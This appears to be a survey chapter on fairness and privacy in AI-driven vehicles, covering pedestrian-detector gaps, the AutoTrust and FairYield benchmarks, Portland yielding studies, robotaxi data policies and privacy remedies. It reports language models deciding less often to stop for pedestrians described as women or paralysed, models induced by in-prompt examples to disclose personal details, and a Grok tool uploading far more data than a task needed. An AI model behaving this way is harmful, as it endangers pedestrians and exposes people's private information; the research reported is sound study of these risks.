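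Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined posture in 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The eight detectors they tested were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, had straight arms or were in side view. The side-view result is the most worrying, because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it. The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were hidden than when their head or upper body was, which puts anyone stepping out from behind a parked car at a disadvantage. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people and also had the smallest gaps between groups, so accuracy and fairness went together in this study.

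### When the driver's description changes the answer

AutoTrust, the benchmark that compared two general-purpose VLMs with four tuned for driving, also tests whether describing the driver changes a model's answers about the road. Xing, Hua and colleagues preceded each question about the scene with a sentence about the driver, such as one saying that the driver was young. The correct answer does not depend on the driver, so accuracy should not change.

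The benchmark uses two measures. Let acc(g) be the model's accuracy when the prompt places the driver in group g:

accuracy gap = highest acc(g) − lowest acc(g)

worst-group accuracy = lowest acc(g)

A good model has a small gap and a high worst-group accuracy. The table gives results for one of the datasets, CoVLA-mini, which contains Japanese driving scenes. For comparison, the table also includes the gap when the added sentence named the car's brand instead of describing the driver. Gaps are in percentage points.

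| Model | Gap by driver's gender | Gap by driver's race | Gap by car brand | Worst-group accuracy by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4.33 | 68.38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.10 | 4.28 | 3.09 | 66.14% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 0.25 | 2.69 | 3.48 | 51.69% |
| Dolphins | 0.05 | 18.37 | 11.50 | 38.25% |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 35.11% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 25.05% |

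Dolphins answered 56.6% of the questions correctly when the prompt described an Asian driver and 38.3% when it described a Native American one. Social stereotypes may explain only part of this gap, because the model's accuracy also fell from 57.1% with a Toyota to 45.6% with a Ferrari, and in three of the other models the brand mattered more than the driver's race. Some models may lose accuracy whenever the prompt contains an unusual word. Testing the models with a neutral sentence of the same length would help separate this effect from stereotyping.

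A small gap between groups can also make a poor model look better than it is. EM-VLM4AD's answers hardly varied with the driver, but only a quarter of them were right. On another dataset, DriveLM-Challenge scored 48.47% for every gender, age group and race, which suggests that the added sentence had no effect on its answers.

AutoTrust's other fairness test concerns people outside the car. It compares how accurately models answer questions about them, such as what a cyclist is doing, by the person's gender, age and race. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.4% of the time for women and 74.1% for men. Both general-purpose models scored 77.1% for White pedestrians. For Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour, a group that excludes Asians in this test, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.2% and LLaVA-v1.6 scored 68.7%.

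These figures come from 393 questions about only 56 images, or about seven questions per image. The women's results probably come from about 15 images, so one confusing street scene could change them by several points. The questions also test recognition, so they do not measure whether a model that recognises two people equally well would stop for both.

### How human drivers yield

Human drivers do not always stop equally for all pedestrians. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) sent three Black men and three White men to a marked crossing without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore identical clothes. Each stepped up to the kerb, turned slightly towards the traffic and waited until a driver clearly yielded.

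In 88 crossings, an average of 2.02 cars passed a Black pedestrian before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a White pedestrian. Black pedestrians waited 32% longer on average, 9.79 seconds compared with 7.40. The first driver to arrive stopped for 48.8% of the Black pedestrians and 55.6% of the White ones, but with so few crossings that gap could easily be due to chance. Oregon law required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had stepped into the crossing, so the experiment measured whether drivers stopped voluntarily.

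A follow-up, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017), only partly confirmed these results. It studied another Portland junction before and after the city marked a crossing, and this time included women. At the unmarked crossing, a driver stopped in only 60 of 319 trials, with no clear difference by race. After the city added stripes, signs and a stop line, a driver stopped in 396 of 409 trials. The first driver now stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, but average waiting times did not differ significantly. Drivers also left Black pedestrians less room, stopping beyond the stop line in 71% of trials with Black men and 48% with White men.

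The unmarked crossing also shows why it is hard to test models for bias. When few drivers stop for anyone, the stopping rates for two groups can't differ by much, so similar rates are weak evidence of fairness.

### FairYield's text test

In September 2026 Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, introduced FairYield, a benchmark that puts the same decision to language models. It measures the yield rate, the share of scenes in which the model says the car should stop for a pedestrian. The text version changes only the description of the pedestrian:

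1. The researchers gathered 23,812 street images from three public datasets, each with a single labelled pedestrian.
2. They selected 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame.
3. A vision-language model, Qwen-3-VL, described each scene in no more than five sentences.
4. The researchers deleted any mention of gender and discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop. This left 3,157 scenes.
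5. They added one characteristic, such as "female", "Muslim" or "blind", and asked each model whether the car should stop.

The characteristics were gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone and wealth, and the researchers also combined gender with ethnicity, age and disability. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the much larger GPT-4o. For each scene they took the model's more probable answer, so repeating the test would give the same result.

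| Model | Median yield rate | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 92% with gender unstated, 61% for women, 10% for "paralysed" |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed", at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men, lower with gender unstated |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | Gaps of about 0.5 points, including between religions |

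Qwen-3's differences are large. It chose to stop in about 980 fewer scenes when the researchers added that the pedestrian was a woman. The gap between women and men was smaller, because the rate for men lay between the two figures in the table. Combining characteristics lowered some of Qwen-3's rates considerably.

All four models yielded less often to pedestrians described as paralysed. The word may have conflicted with the rest of the text, which described someone about to cross. A model might predict that a paralysed person will not move into the road, which would be a dangerous mistake if the person uses a wheelchair. This cannot explain why Qwen-3 also had low yielding rates for "nonspeaking" and "ADHD", since neither affects whether a person can cross.

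GPT-4o's differences are tiny by comparison. It yielded slightly less often to Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than to Jewish ones, and a gap of 0.5 percentage points is about 16 of the 3,157 scenes. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers compared many pairs of groups and report no correction for multiple comparisons. At their 5% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between groups that the model treats equally would appear significant by chance. Qwen-3's largest gaps are far too big for chance to explain.

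### FairYield's image test

Photographs are harder to compare, because no dataset shows the same street at the same moment with a different person in it. FairYield therefore compares each vision-language model's answers with one another. The researchers first ask the model whether the pedestrian intends to cross and whether the car must stop for them to cross safely, and keep only the images for which it answers yes to both. They then ask, in separate prompts, whether the car should stop and which gender, skin tone or other characteristic the pedestrian appears to have. A fair model's decision to stop should not vary with the characteristic it assigns to the pedestrian.

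GPT-4o refused to guess such characteristics, so the researchers could not include it. The other four models have 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Model | Median yield rate | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | 15% | 20% for Black and Southeast Asian people, 10% for White, East Asian and Hispanic people |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | 7% for fair skin, 6% for brown, 0% for dark |
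| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | 50% for Indian people, below 4% for most other ethnicities |

Qwen-2.5-VL's result resembles that of the drivers in Portland, but SPHINX stopped twice as often for people it judged to be Black as for those it judged to be White. Even Qwen-2.5-VL's stopping rate did not fall steadily as skin became darker, because it was higher for "brown" skin than for "medium".

The scene may explain part of these gaps. In a photograph of a badly lit street, a model might be more likely to guess that a person has dark skin and also more likely to miss reasons for stopping. The guess may also be wrong. Yoldas and colleagues point out that the gaps measure how the model treats people it predicts are in a group, which may differ from how it treats the group's actual members. They consider this test less robust than the text version.

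The low yield rates are a bigger problem than the gaps between groups. The models had already labeled stopping as necessary in every one of these images, but Qwen-2.5-VL still instructed the car to keep going for 93% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and all of those it classified as dark-skinned. Raising the second group's yield rate to match the first would let the model pass a test of equality, but it would still fail to stop for 93% of people in both groups.

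Models that plan a path also respond poorly to pedestrians. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited a pedestrian out of 246 real street scenes and compared the paths that six driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, planned with and without the person. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person later went. Adding the pedestrian back made the model genuinely avoid the person in 15 of these cases (1.9%).

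That figure probably understates what the models can do. The recorded car was standing still in most scenes, so the researchers told the models that it was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. Models that also received earlier frames may have been given conflicting information. The study covered only the first 2.5 seconds of each path, and the models could not correct their plans as the scene developed.

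### From biased answers to biased driving

None of the models in FairYield was a production driving system, and most were small. They answered questions about text or single images. A biased answer might have little effect in a model like ORION, whose driving hardly depends on what its text means, but it would directly affect how the car drives if the planner applied a fixed rule to the answer "do not stop".

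The evidence that models inherit this bias from human drivers is also weak. In the follow-up study in Portland, the first driver to reach the marked crossing stopped more often for women than for men, while Qwen-3 stopped less often for women. Goddard and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians with a cane, but several text models yielded less often to people with disabilities. The models may have learned some of these associations from text unrelated to traffic.

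The same bias could do more harm in a fleet of identical cars than among human drivers. If each approaching car stopped with probability p, independently of the others, an average of (1 − p)/p cars would pass before one stopped. At Qwen-3's stopping rates of 92%, 61% and 10%, that average would be 0.09, 0.64 and nine cars, respectively. But cars that run the same software do not decide independently. If one drives past a person because of how they look, the next will probably do the same, and the person may lose patience and step into the road.

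A better image test would change only the pedestrian. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes instructions for editing a face so that the person's apparent race and gender change while the background, pose and clothing stay the same. Faces in driving footage are often too small for this, so researchers would have to edit the whole visible person. In an image 448 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view, a face 20 centimetres high is less than three pixels tall at a distance of 25 metres.

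Testers would also need a control edit that leaves the person's characteristics unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that making the image look like night moved every model's path further, on average, than removing the pedestrian did. Without a control, testers could mistake this general sensitivity to altered pixels for racial bias.

### Remedies tested and proposed

When one model describes the scene and another decides what to do, the simplest remedy for bias is to remove personal details from the description before the second model reads it. A filter could replace "a woman is about to cross" with "a pedestrian is about to cross". Such a filter would have details to remove, because Qwen-3-VL mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times while writing FairYield's scene descriptions, although the prompt did not ask for it.

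FairYield gives indirect evidence for filtering gender out of pedestrian descriptions, since its unaltered descriptions match a perfect gender filter's output. Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians with these descriptions. But Mistral stopped slightly less often without gender than with it, so filtering does not raise every model's yield rate. Yoldas and colleagues did not test a filter in a driving system. A filter would also have to remove indirect clues to gender, such as clothing, and it can't help a VLA that plans directly from the image.

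Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A developer could average the activations for many scenes that mention a woman, then for the same scenes with her gender left out, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction that roughly represents the characteristic. While the model is deciding whether to stop, the program would remove the component along that direction from its activations. This could work with images as well as text, but it requires access to the model's internals and might also remove useful information. Yoldas and colleagues only propose steering, along with giving the model worked examples or asking it to reason step by step.

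An ordinary program could decide when to yield instead of the language model, using a fixed rule that the car must stop whenever a pedestrian is waiting at a marked crossing and the car can brake comfortably. Because the program receives only positions, speeds and road markings, the pedestrian's appearance cannot affect the decision. The rule would have to go beyond the legal minimum in a place like Oregon, where pedestrians waiting at the kerb have no right of way until they step into the crossing.

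Neither FairYield nor AutoTrust tests such a rule in a system that uses a language model. The closest evidence comes from human drivers. Marking the crossing in Portland raised the share of trials in which a driver stopped from 19% to 97%, but the first driver still favoured White pedestrians. Kahn and colleagues recommend further markings and stricter enforcement so that drivers no longer treat stopping as optional. A program can follow a rule more consistently than people do, but only for pedestrians it has detected.

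To address unequal detection, developers can collect more images of the people their detectors miss and report miss rates for each group. Reporting by group would have exposed Faster R-CNN's poor results on children. Li and colleagues found that gaps in detection by age and gender were smaller during the day than at night, so sensors that do not depend on daylight might help, but their study tested only camera images.

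### Characteristics that should change how a car drives

A self-driving car can treat people equally and still drive differently around some of them. A pedestrian's race, religion or wealth gives it no reason to do so, but blindness or young age can, because these affect what a person is likely to notice and do. A blind pedestrian can't see that a car has failed to slow down, and a young child may run into the road without looking.

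The law already treats some pedestrians differently. White cane laws give blind pedestrians the right of way, according to Eugene Bourquin, who teaches blind people to travel independently. Human drivers do not follow such rules reliably. *Driver Behavior in Yielding to Sighted and Blind Pedestrians at Roundabouts* (Geruschat and Hassan, 2005) found that a long cane affected drivers' willingness to yield only under some conditions.

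A developer could allow personal characteristics to make the system more cautious but never less. On FairYield, the model would have to yield to every described group at least as often as it does in the same scenes with no description. Qwen-3 would fail, because it yielded 61% of the time for women and 10% for paralysed people, compared with 92% without a description. A model that stopped more often for blind people than for anyone else would pass, although a test that counted every difference as bias would penalise it.

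The car can often respond to what a person does without classifying them. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second crosses a seven-metre road in 5 seconds, while someone who moves at 0.8 metres per second needs almost 9. A car that waits until the road is clear gives the slower person enough time, whether they are slow because of age, disability or a heavy suitcase. It also avoids guessing whether a stranger is disabled, which is intrusive and prone to error.

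Blindness is harder to infer from movement, so a visible cane or guide dog is useful evidence. A filter that removed every reference to disability would discard that evidence. If the system mistakes an umbrella for a cane, the car usually waits a few seconds unnecessarily, which is far less serious than missing a real cane.

A self-driving car should slow down near schools and playgrounds, and beside rows of parked cars on residential streets, even if its sensors have not found a child. Detectors miss children more than any other group, so a rule that applies only when the system recognises a child will often fail. If the car has already slowed from 50 to 30 km/h when someone steps off the kerb, it needs about 14 metres to stop instead of 30, assuming a one-second reaction time and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared.

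## Leakage of personal information from cameras, cabins and models

Personal information can leak from a driving system in four ways: recording, inference, disclosure and memorisation. Suppose a robotaxi passes a woman leaving a cancer clinic. The cameras record her face. A VLM may then infer something not shown directly in the footage, such as the name of the clinic from the shops beside it. Disclosure occurs if the model gives this information to someone who has no right to it. If a developer trains a model on the clip, the model may also memorise a detail, such as her number plate, that an outsider might later extract.

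Personal information leaks when it reaches people who are not entitled to it, and the more a car records and infers, the more there is to leak. Passers-by and other drivers have the least control, because they never agreed to the filming and may not know which company to ask about it. A passenger who opens an account accepts a privacy policy, but a friend who shares the ride may never have seen it. A privately owned car also builds up a record of where its owner lives, works and worships.

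Leakage becomes a safety matter when someone dangerous can learn from it where a person is or will be. A stalker could use a live location, a home address or a regular route. Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy that it may share a teenager's live location and trip history with the parent or guardian who manages the account. That is useful to a worried parent, but it would be dangerous if the teenager had fled that parent's violence. Other leaks violate people's rights without putting them in physical danger, as when an insurer raises a driver's premium using data the driver never agreed to share.

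### How often models refuse intrusive questions

In the AutoTrust benchmark, Xing, Hua and colleagues asked models for information that the models should withhold about people, vehicles and locations in front-camera images. The reported percentages imply 324 questions about people, 632 about vehicles and 1,189 about locations, which add up to the benchmark's total of 2,145.

The sample prompt about people tells the model not to disclose personal information, but then asks for each person's apparent gender, ethnicity and age, and for a profile including details such as income and job. The researchers count a refusal as the right response. They used three settings: no examples, examples of a model refusing, and examples of a model disclosing the information. The table gives refusal rates with no examples, with one example of refusal, and with one example of disclosure.

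| Model | People, no example | People, refusing example | People, disclosing example | Location, no example | Location, refusing example | Location, disclosing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.46% | 100% | 98.46% | 35.24% | 99.92% | 15.14% |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 87.96% | 92.90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 30.56% | 79.32% | 9.57% | 4.04% | 100% | 1.01% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
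| Dolphins | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 0% | 7.72% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DriveLM-Agent seems to have copied whatever the example in its prompt did. Dolphins needed two examples of refusal before it refused 67% of the questions about people and all of those about locations. Only GPT-4o-mini kept refusing questions about people in every setting. A developer can easily add examples of refusal to a prompt, but anyone else who can write to the prompt can add examples that disclose personal information.

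For the vehicle questions, the researchers also measured accuracy. When given no example, GPT-4o-mini refused two of the 632 questions and answered the rest accurately, while LLaVA-v1.6 and DriveLM-Agent answered all 632 accurately. The accurate answers probably concern visible details such as a vehicle's condition rather than number plates, because the images come from nuScenes, whose publishers blurred faces and plates before release. EM-VLM4AD leaked almost nothing because nearly all its answers were wrong. It answered only 0.16% of the questions accurately.

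An example meant to elicit disclosure sometimes made a model refuse more often. It raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on vehicle questions from 0.32% to 84.97%, perhaps because it made the privacy problem more obvious. The refusal rates cover only intrusive questions, so a model that refused every question would score 100% but be useless to a planner.

### Working out where a picture was taken

AutoTrust did not check whether the models' answers about location were right. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately 25 general-purpose VLMs could locate images from four sets. The models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. A typical frame from a car's camera is closer to a generic street-level image.

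*GeoShield* (2025) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located personal photographs to street level in 60% of cases. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 50 private selfies, in which o3 was far more accurate than people without special training. The two papers probably describe the same experiment, in which case 60% means about 30 photographs.

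Text that accompanies an image can also reveal where it was taken. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested how accurately models could locate Korean street views when given the images alone, with a plain caption, or with a caption containing the kind of detail that people reveal in posts. The detailed captions raised accuracy substantially, and the type of input mattered more than the size or design of the model. The models' guesses were skewed towards major cities.

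The risk arises when someone obtains footage without coordinates, for example from a public dataset, and uses a VLM to work out where it was filmed. The car's operator rarely needs a VLM for this, because the car records its own position. If a clip begins in a driveway at seven in the morning, anyone who identifies the street may also learn where the driver lives. These experiments do not establish how well a model tuned for driving could locate such footage.

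### What models remember from training

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which attackers extracted hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. Extraction was easier from larger models and for passages that appeared more often in the training data.

Images are a less obvious source of leaks, because developers usually train a VLM to predict text, not to reproduce the picture. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted a person's "favourite number" into training images as a harmless substitute for something like a social security number. The number was irrelevant to the task the model was learning. Asking the model for the number almost never worked. Membership inference, which only tries to tell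 whether a particular number was in the training data, worked better, reaching an AUROC of about 70% after 100 passes through the data (50% is chance).

A passer-by who appears in one clip therefore faces little risk of direct extraction, at least from models like these. The risk may be greater for a car that is always parked on a robotaxi's usual route, because the fleet could film its plate hundreds of times. The experiment did not use driving models, so it supports these inferences only by analogy.

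### From a spoken request to the cloud

Suppose a Tesla driver asks Grok, the cabin assistant, to add a stop at a fertility clinic. The request passes through several hands:

1. The cabin microphone picks up the driver's words, and possibly a passenger's.
2. The car sends the request to xAI over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. This is the first point at which the data leaves the car.
3. xAI processes the request under its own privacy notice. If the driver has signed in, the conversation can appear on their other devices.
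4. xAI may pass data on to contractors and related companies.
5. The answer returns to the car, which now has the clinic as a destination.

According to Tesla's undated support page *Grok*, conversations "remain anonymous to Tesla" and Tesla does not link them to the driver or the car. This does not make the driver anonymous to xAI. Drivers can use a guest mode without an account, but mentioning a home address in a request may still identify them. The page also states that Grok issues no commands to the vehicle, but it can now issue navigation commands.

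The fourth step comes from xAI's privacy policy, as Mathews (2025) described it soon after the launch in *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot*. Mathews also asked whether Grok would capture everything said in the car once someone activated it. Tesla and xAI did not respond to her requests for comment.

Software can also send far more data than a task requires. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports a test in which Grok Build, a programming tool from the same developer (by then called SpaceXAI), uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed. Musk promised to delete all user data uploaded up to then. The case did not involve cars, but a driver would have just as much trouble noticing an excessive upload.

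### From a camera frame to a training set

Robotaxi companies differ in what they record. The table compares Waymo's policy of August 2026 with Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, which is undated.

| Data | Waymo | Tesla Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin video | Recorded during trips | Off by default, except for support requests, emergencies and checking which seats are occupied |
| Cabin audio | Recorded during support calls or when a rider turns on the microphones | Sent during support requests or when a safety event requires help |
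| Outside video | Used to drive, make maps, and test and improve the cars | Processed in the car by default, with some clips sent to Tesla |

Riders in Tesla's invitation-only early access programme get less protection, because Tesla collects cabin camera and sound data from them by default.

After a collision, an airbag deployment or an emergency stop, a Tesla robotaxi can send a clip of up to 30 seconds from its outside cameras, linked to the rider's account and possibly marked with the time and place. It can also send clips for training, which Tesla does not link to an account. Removing the link protects the rider, but a pedestrian's face can still appear in the clip. In privately owned Teslas, the owner must consent before the car shares recordings for training, according to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, but Tesla does not ask the people filmed outside the car for consent.

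Companies can also share the footage they collect. Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data* explains that the company films public roads from ordinary vehicles and shares the recordings with partners that develop self-driving cars. The partners' contracts prohibit them from identifying or profiling anyone. Uber has grounds to act against a partner that breaks its contract, but doing so can't undo a disclosure.

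Cabin video may also become training data. In April 2025, an unreleased page from Waymo's app leaked. It offered riders a way to opt out of having their personal information, including interior camera data linked to their identity, used to train generative AI. Waymo told Gizmodo that the page contained inaccurate placeholder text, but confirmed that it used the data to train models for purposes such as safety, checking that cars are clean and finding lost items.

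### When the police or an insurer gets the data

In July 2026 police in San Mateo, California, stopped a Waymo carrying two 15-year-olds. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that the two had allegedly been drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from the car. According to the police, Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and alerted officers. A police spokesperson said that the call was about a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle, so officers made a high-risk traffic stop. They released the teenagers to their parents, and charges were possible depending on the cabin video.

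The police account does not indicate that a language model interpreted the scene. But the case shows how disclosure can affect safety, because armed officers may react very differently if they expect a real gun rather than a toy. A VLM monitoring the cabin could create the same danger by hallucinating a weapon.

Police can also obtain footage of people outside the car. In 2025, video from a Waymo helped Los Angeles police investigate a hit-and-run. Neuman reports that Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of that year and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Those figures cover all of Google's platforms and Waymo, so they do not measure how often police request robotaxi video.

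The best-documented commercial case, which involves no language model, is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) action against General Motors. The FTC alleged that the company used a misleading enrolment process for its OnStar Smart Driver feature, then sold data on drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour without their consent. The data came from millions of vehicles, and the FTC noted that companies can use such data to set insurance rates. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) dates the final order to 14 January 2026.

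The order bans GM from giving this data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Drivers can request a copy or deletion of their data and, where the car's technology allows, turn off precise location tracking. A cabin assistant that records destinations collects similar information, along with the reasons a driver gives for going there.

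### Rules in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a face in the background of a video. It requires a legal basis for each use. Companies cannot get consent from every pedestrian their cars pass, so Waymo and Uber rely on "legitimate interest" for much of their camera data, meaning their reasons for using it must outweigh the effect on the people filmed. Waymo relies on consent for microphone recordings that it uses to investigate safety problems or fraud.

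People can ask for access to their data or object to its use, but a passer-by may struggle to do so. In the United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, Waymo provides a form for people its outside cameras may have filmed. Applicants must give a precise time and place, and those who request access receive about 30 seconds of blurred video. Someone who knows only that a Waymo passed that week would probably get nothing.

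In the United States, privacy protection comes partly from state laws. California, Texas and Virginia give residents the right to see, correct or delete their data and to opt out of its sale. Waymo acknowledges that, under California's definition of selling, it may sell identifiers and records of online activity to advertising partners unless riders opt out. It does not list camera footage among the data it sells. The FTC brought its case against GM under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

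China has had data rules specific to cars since October 2021 and a general privacy law since November 2021. The car rules encourage companies to process data inside the vehicle and to leave collection off by default. If a company can't get consent from people outside the car, it must anonymise the footage before sending it out of the vehicle, for example by deleting frames or obscuring faces. The rules also class outside video that contains faces or number plates as "important data", which companies must store in China and can export only after a government security assessment. Uber's practice of sharing unblurred faces with partners would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

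### Blurring and onboard processing

Blurring is the most common protection for recorded footage, but missing fewer faces means blurring more of the image needlessly. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) reports a test of an anonymising program with no minimum face size. The program missed only 9 of 349 faces but blurred 675 areas that contained no face, about five times as many as when it ignored faces smaller than eight pixels. On a larger set of images, it missed 43 of 3,597 faces and made 34,638 false detections. It missed 40 of 610 number plates in the smaller set.

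Uber does not blur faces in its training data, arguing that eye contact or a quick turn of the head helps a model predict whether a pedestrian will cross. *R-LiViT* (2025), which introduces a dataset from roadside cameras, reports that training detectors on anonymised images caused no significant loss in performance when they were tested on original images. Faster R-CNN's score for detecting people was 37.65 after training on original images and 37.55 after training on anonymised ones.

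The two positions are compatible because *R-LiViT* tested whether a detector could find a person, which depends mostly on the body, while Uber's concern is predicting what the person will do next. Uber gives no measurements, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A developer could test it by training two versions of a prediction model, one with blurred faces and one without, and comparing how early each predicts that someone is about to cross.

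Processing images inside the car prevents leaks during transmission and from company servers. It requires computing power in the car, and NVIDIA's largest driving model already needs more memory than NVIDIA's in-car computer has. The company also loses footage it could have used to correct faults. Stored images can still leak if someone gains access to the car's computer, so the car should delete them as soon as it no longer needs them.

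### Replacing images with text

Blurring faces leaves clothing, posture and belongings visible. *Privacy-Preserving in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Through Vision to Text Transformation* (Rezaei, Sookhak and Patooghy, 2025) proposes a method for roadside cameras that sends a written description instead of the picture. A VLM describes the image, and a second program chooses prompts from a fixed list to bring out relevant details such as vehicles and pedestrians. A retrieval system checks the choice, and the process runs three times.

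The researchers tested privacy by reconstructing pictures and comparing them with the originals using SSIM, a similarity score on which 1 means identical. A lower score therefore means better protection. On one set of face photographs, their method scored 0.85 and AdvFace, an existing method that protects facial features, scored 0.89. On another set, the scores were 0.83 and 0.87.

These results are weak evidence that the text protects anyone. The improvement is small, and 0.85 is surprisingly high for a picture rebuilt from a description. The paper does not explain how the researchers turned the text back into an image, and they did not test whether a reader could identify someone from the description.

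Their measures of text quality work against privacy. The method used about 77% more unique words and included about 50% more detail than existing approaches. The researchers list naming specific people and places among their privacy metrics, and they treat more of it as an improvement.

A hard case shows why detail matters. Suppose the text reads "a woman in a red coat is crossing in a wheelchair" and the camera is in a district of 10,000 people. If half are women, one in 100 uses a wheelchair and one in 50 is wearing a red coat that day, the expected number of matches is:

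10,000 × 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1

This assumes the characteristics are independent, but it shows that three ordinary details can single someone out without a face or a name. The planner needs only "pedestrian in a wheelchair, 12 metres ahead, moving left at 0.8 metres per second". About 100 people in the district would match that description. Removing the wheelchair would protect privacy further, but the planner might then predict that the person will move like someone on foot.

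Even the short version can identify someone if the log includes an exact time and place, because a neighbour may know who crosses there every morning. A company that keeps such logs for statistics could round the time to the hour and the position to the district. But if the images are discarded, nobody can compare the text with the scene to check whether the VLM invented the pedestrian, and an investigator cannot rerun the model with an altered image to find out why the car braked.

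### A filter between the car and the cloud

When a model is too large to run on board, a smaller program in the car can filter what goes out. Take the request "Tell Anna I'm late, then drive to St Mary's School". The filter would work in four steps:

1. The car converts the speech to text, so the driver's voice never leaves it.
2. The filter replaces "Anna" with "Person 1" and "St Mary's School" with "Place 1", and stores the originals on board.
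3. The cloud model returns two instructions: send Person 1 a message about the delay, and set the route to Place 1.
4. The car puts the original names back and carries out the instructions.

This works when the cloud model needs only the structure of the request. But if the driver asks whether the school is open today, the model needs the school's name, so the filter must either let it through or decline the request. The car could ask the driver before sending such details, but frequent questions would be distracting.

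Filters also miss some personal information. If a driver mentioned 20 names a week, a filter that recognised 95% of names would miss an average of one a week. It could also miss phrases that identify a person without naming them, such as "my husband, the mayor". For images, a filter could blur faces before the car sent a picture of a blocked road to a cloud model, though it would have to leave a police officer's hand signals visible.

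### Training without collecting the footage

Federated learning lets a developer train a model without gathering the recordings in one place. Each car trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters. A server then combines the copies, usually giving more weight to cars with more data:

new model = sum over cars of (examples in car / all examples) × that car's model

For a model with 2 billion parameters stored as two-byte numbers, each car would have to send about 4 gigabytes per training round unless the developer compressed the update. Training also requires more memory than driving, and the footage needs labels, which human annotators can't supply if they never see it. The updates can also reveal something about the data used to compute them.

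Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. A training method M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Including a person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. Developers usually provide this protection by capping each example's influence and adding random noise during training.

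Training methods that limit each person's influence on a model reduce its performance most on the rare events that language models are meant to handle. If only one clip shows a child on a pony, for example, the model cannot learn much from it. These methods can also protect privacy less than they appear to if the developer counts each clip as a separate person, because someone who walks the same route every day may appear in hundreds of clips.

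Both methods protect training data. Neither would stop a model from describing the passenger in front of its camera to someone who asks.

### The conflict with bias audits

AutoTrust rewards models for refusing to describe a person's gender, ethnicity and age. Its fairness test sorts pedestrians by these characteristics, but the two do not conflict because the fairness questions do not require the model to name anyone's race.

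The conflict is harder to avoid when the model has to supply the labels. FairYield's image test required this, and GPT-4o was left out of the results because it refused to guess such characteristics. A refusal does not show that a model treats people equally, because the model may still react to skin colour when it decides whether to stop. The refusal also makes this harder to detect.

Auditors can resolve much of the conflict by keeping the labels away from the model. They could film volunteers who describe themselves and agree to the use of their data, then ask the model only whether the car should stop. The model could keep refusing personal questions in everyday use. The volunteers' descriptions would also be more accurate than a model's guesses from blurry images.

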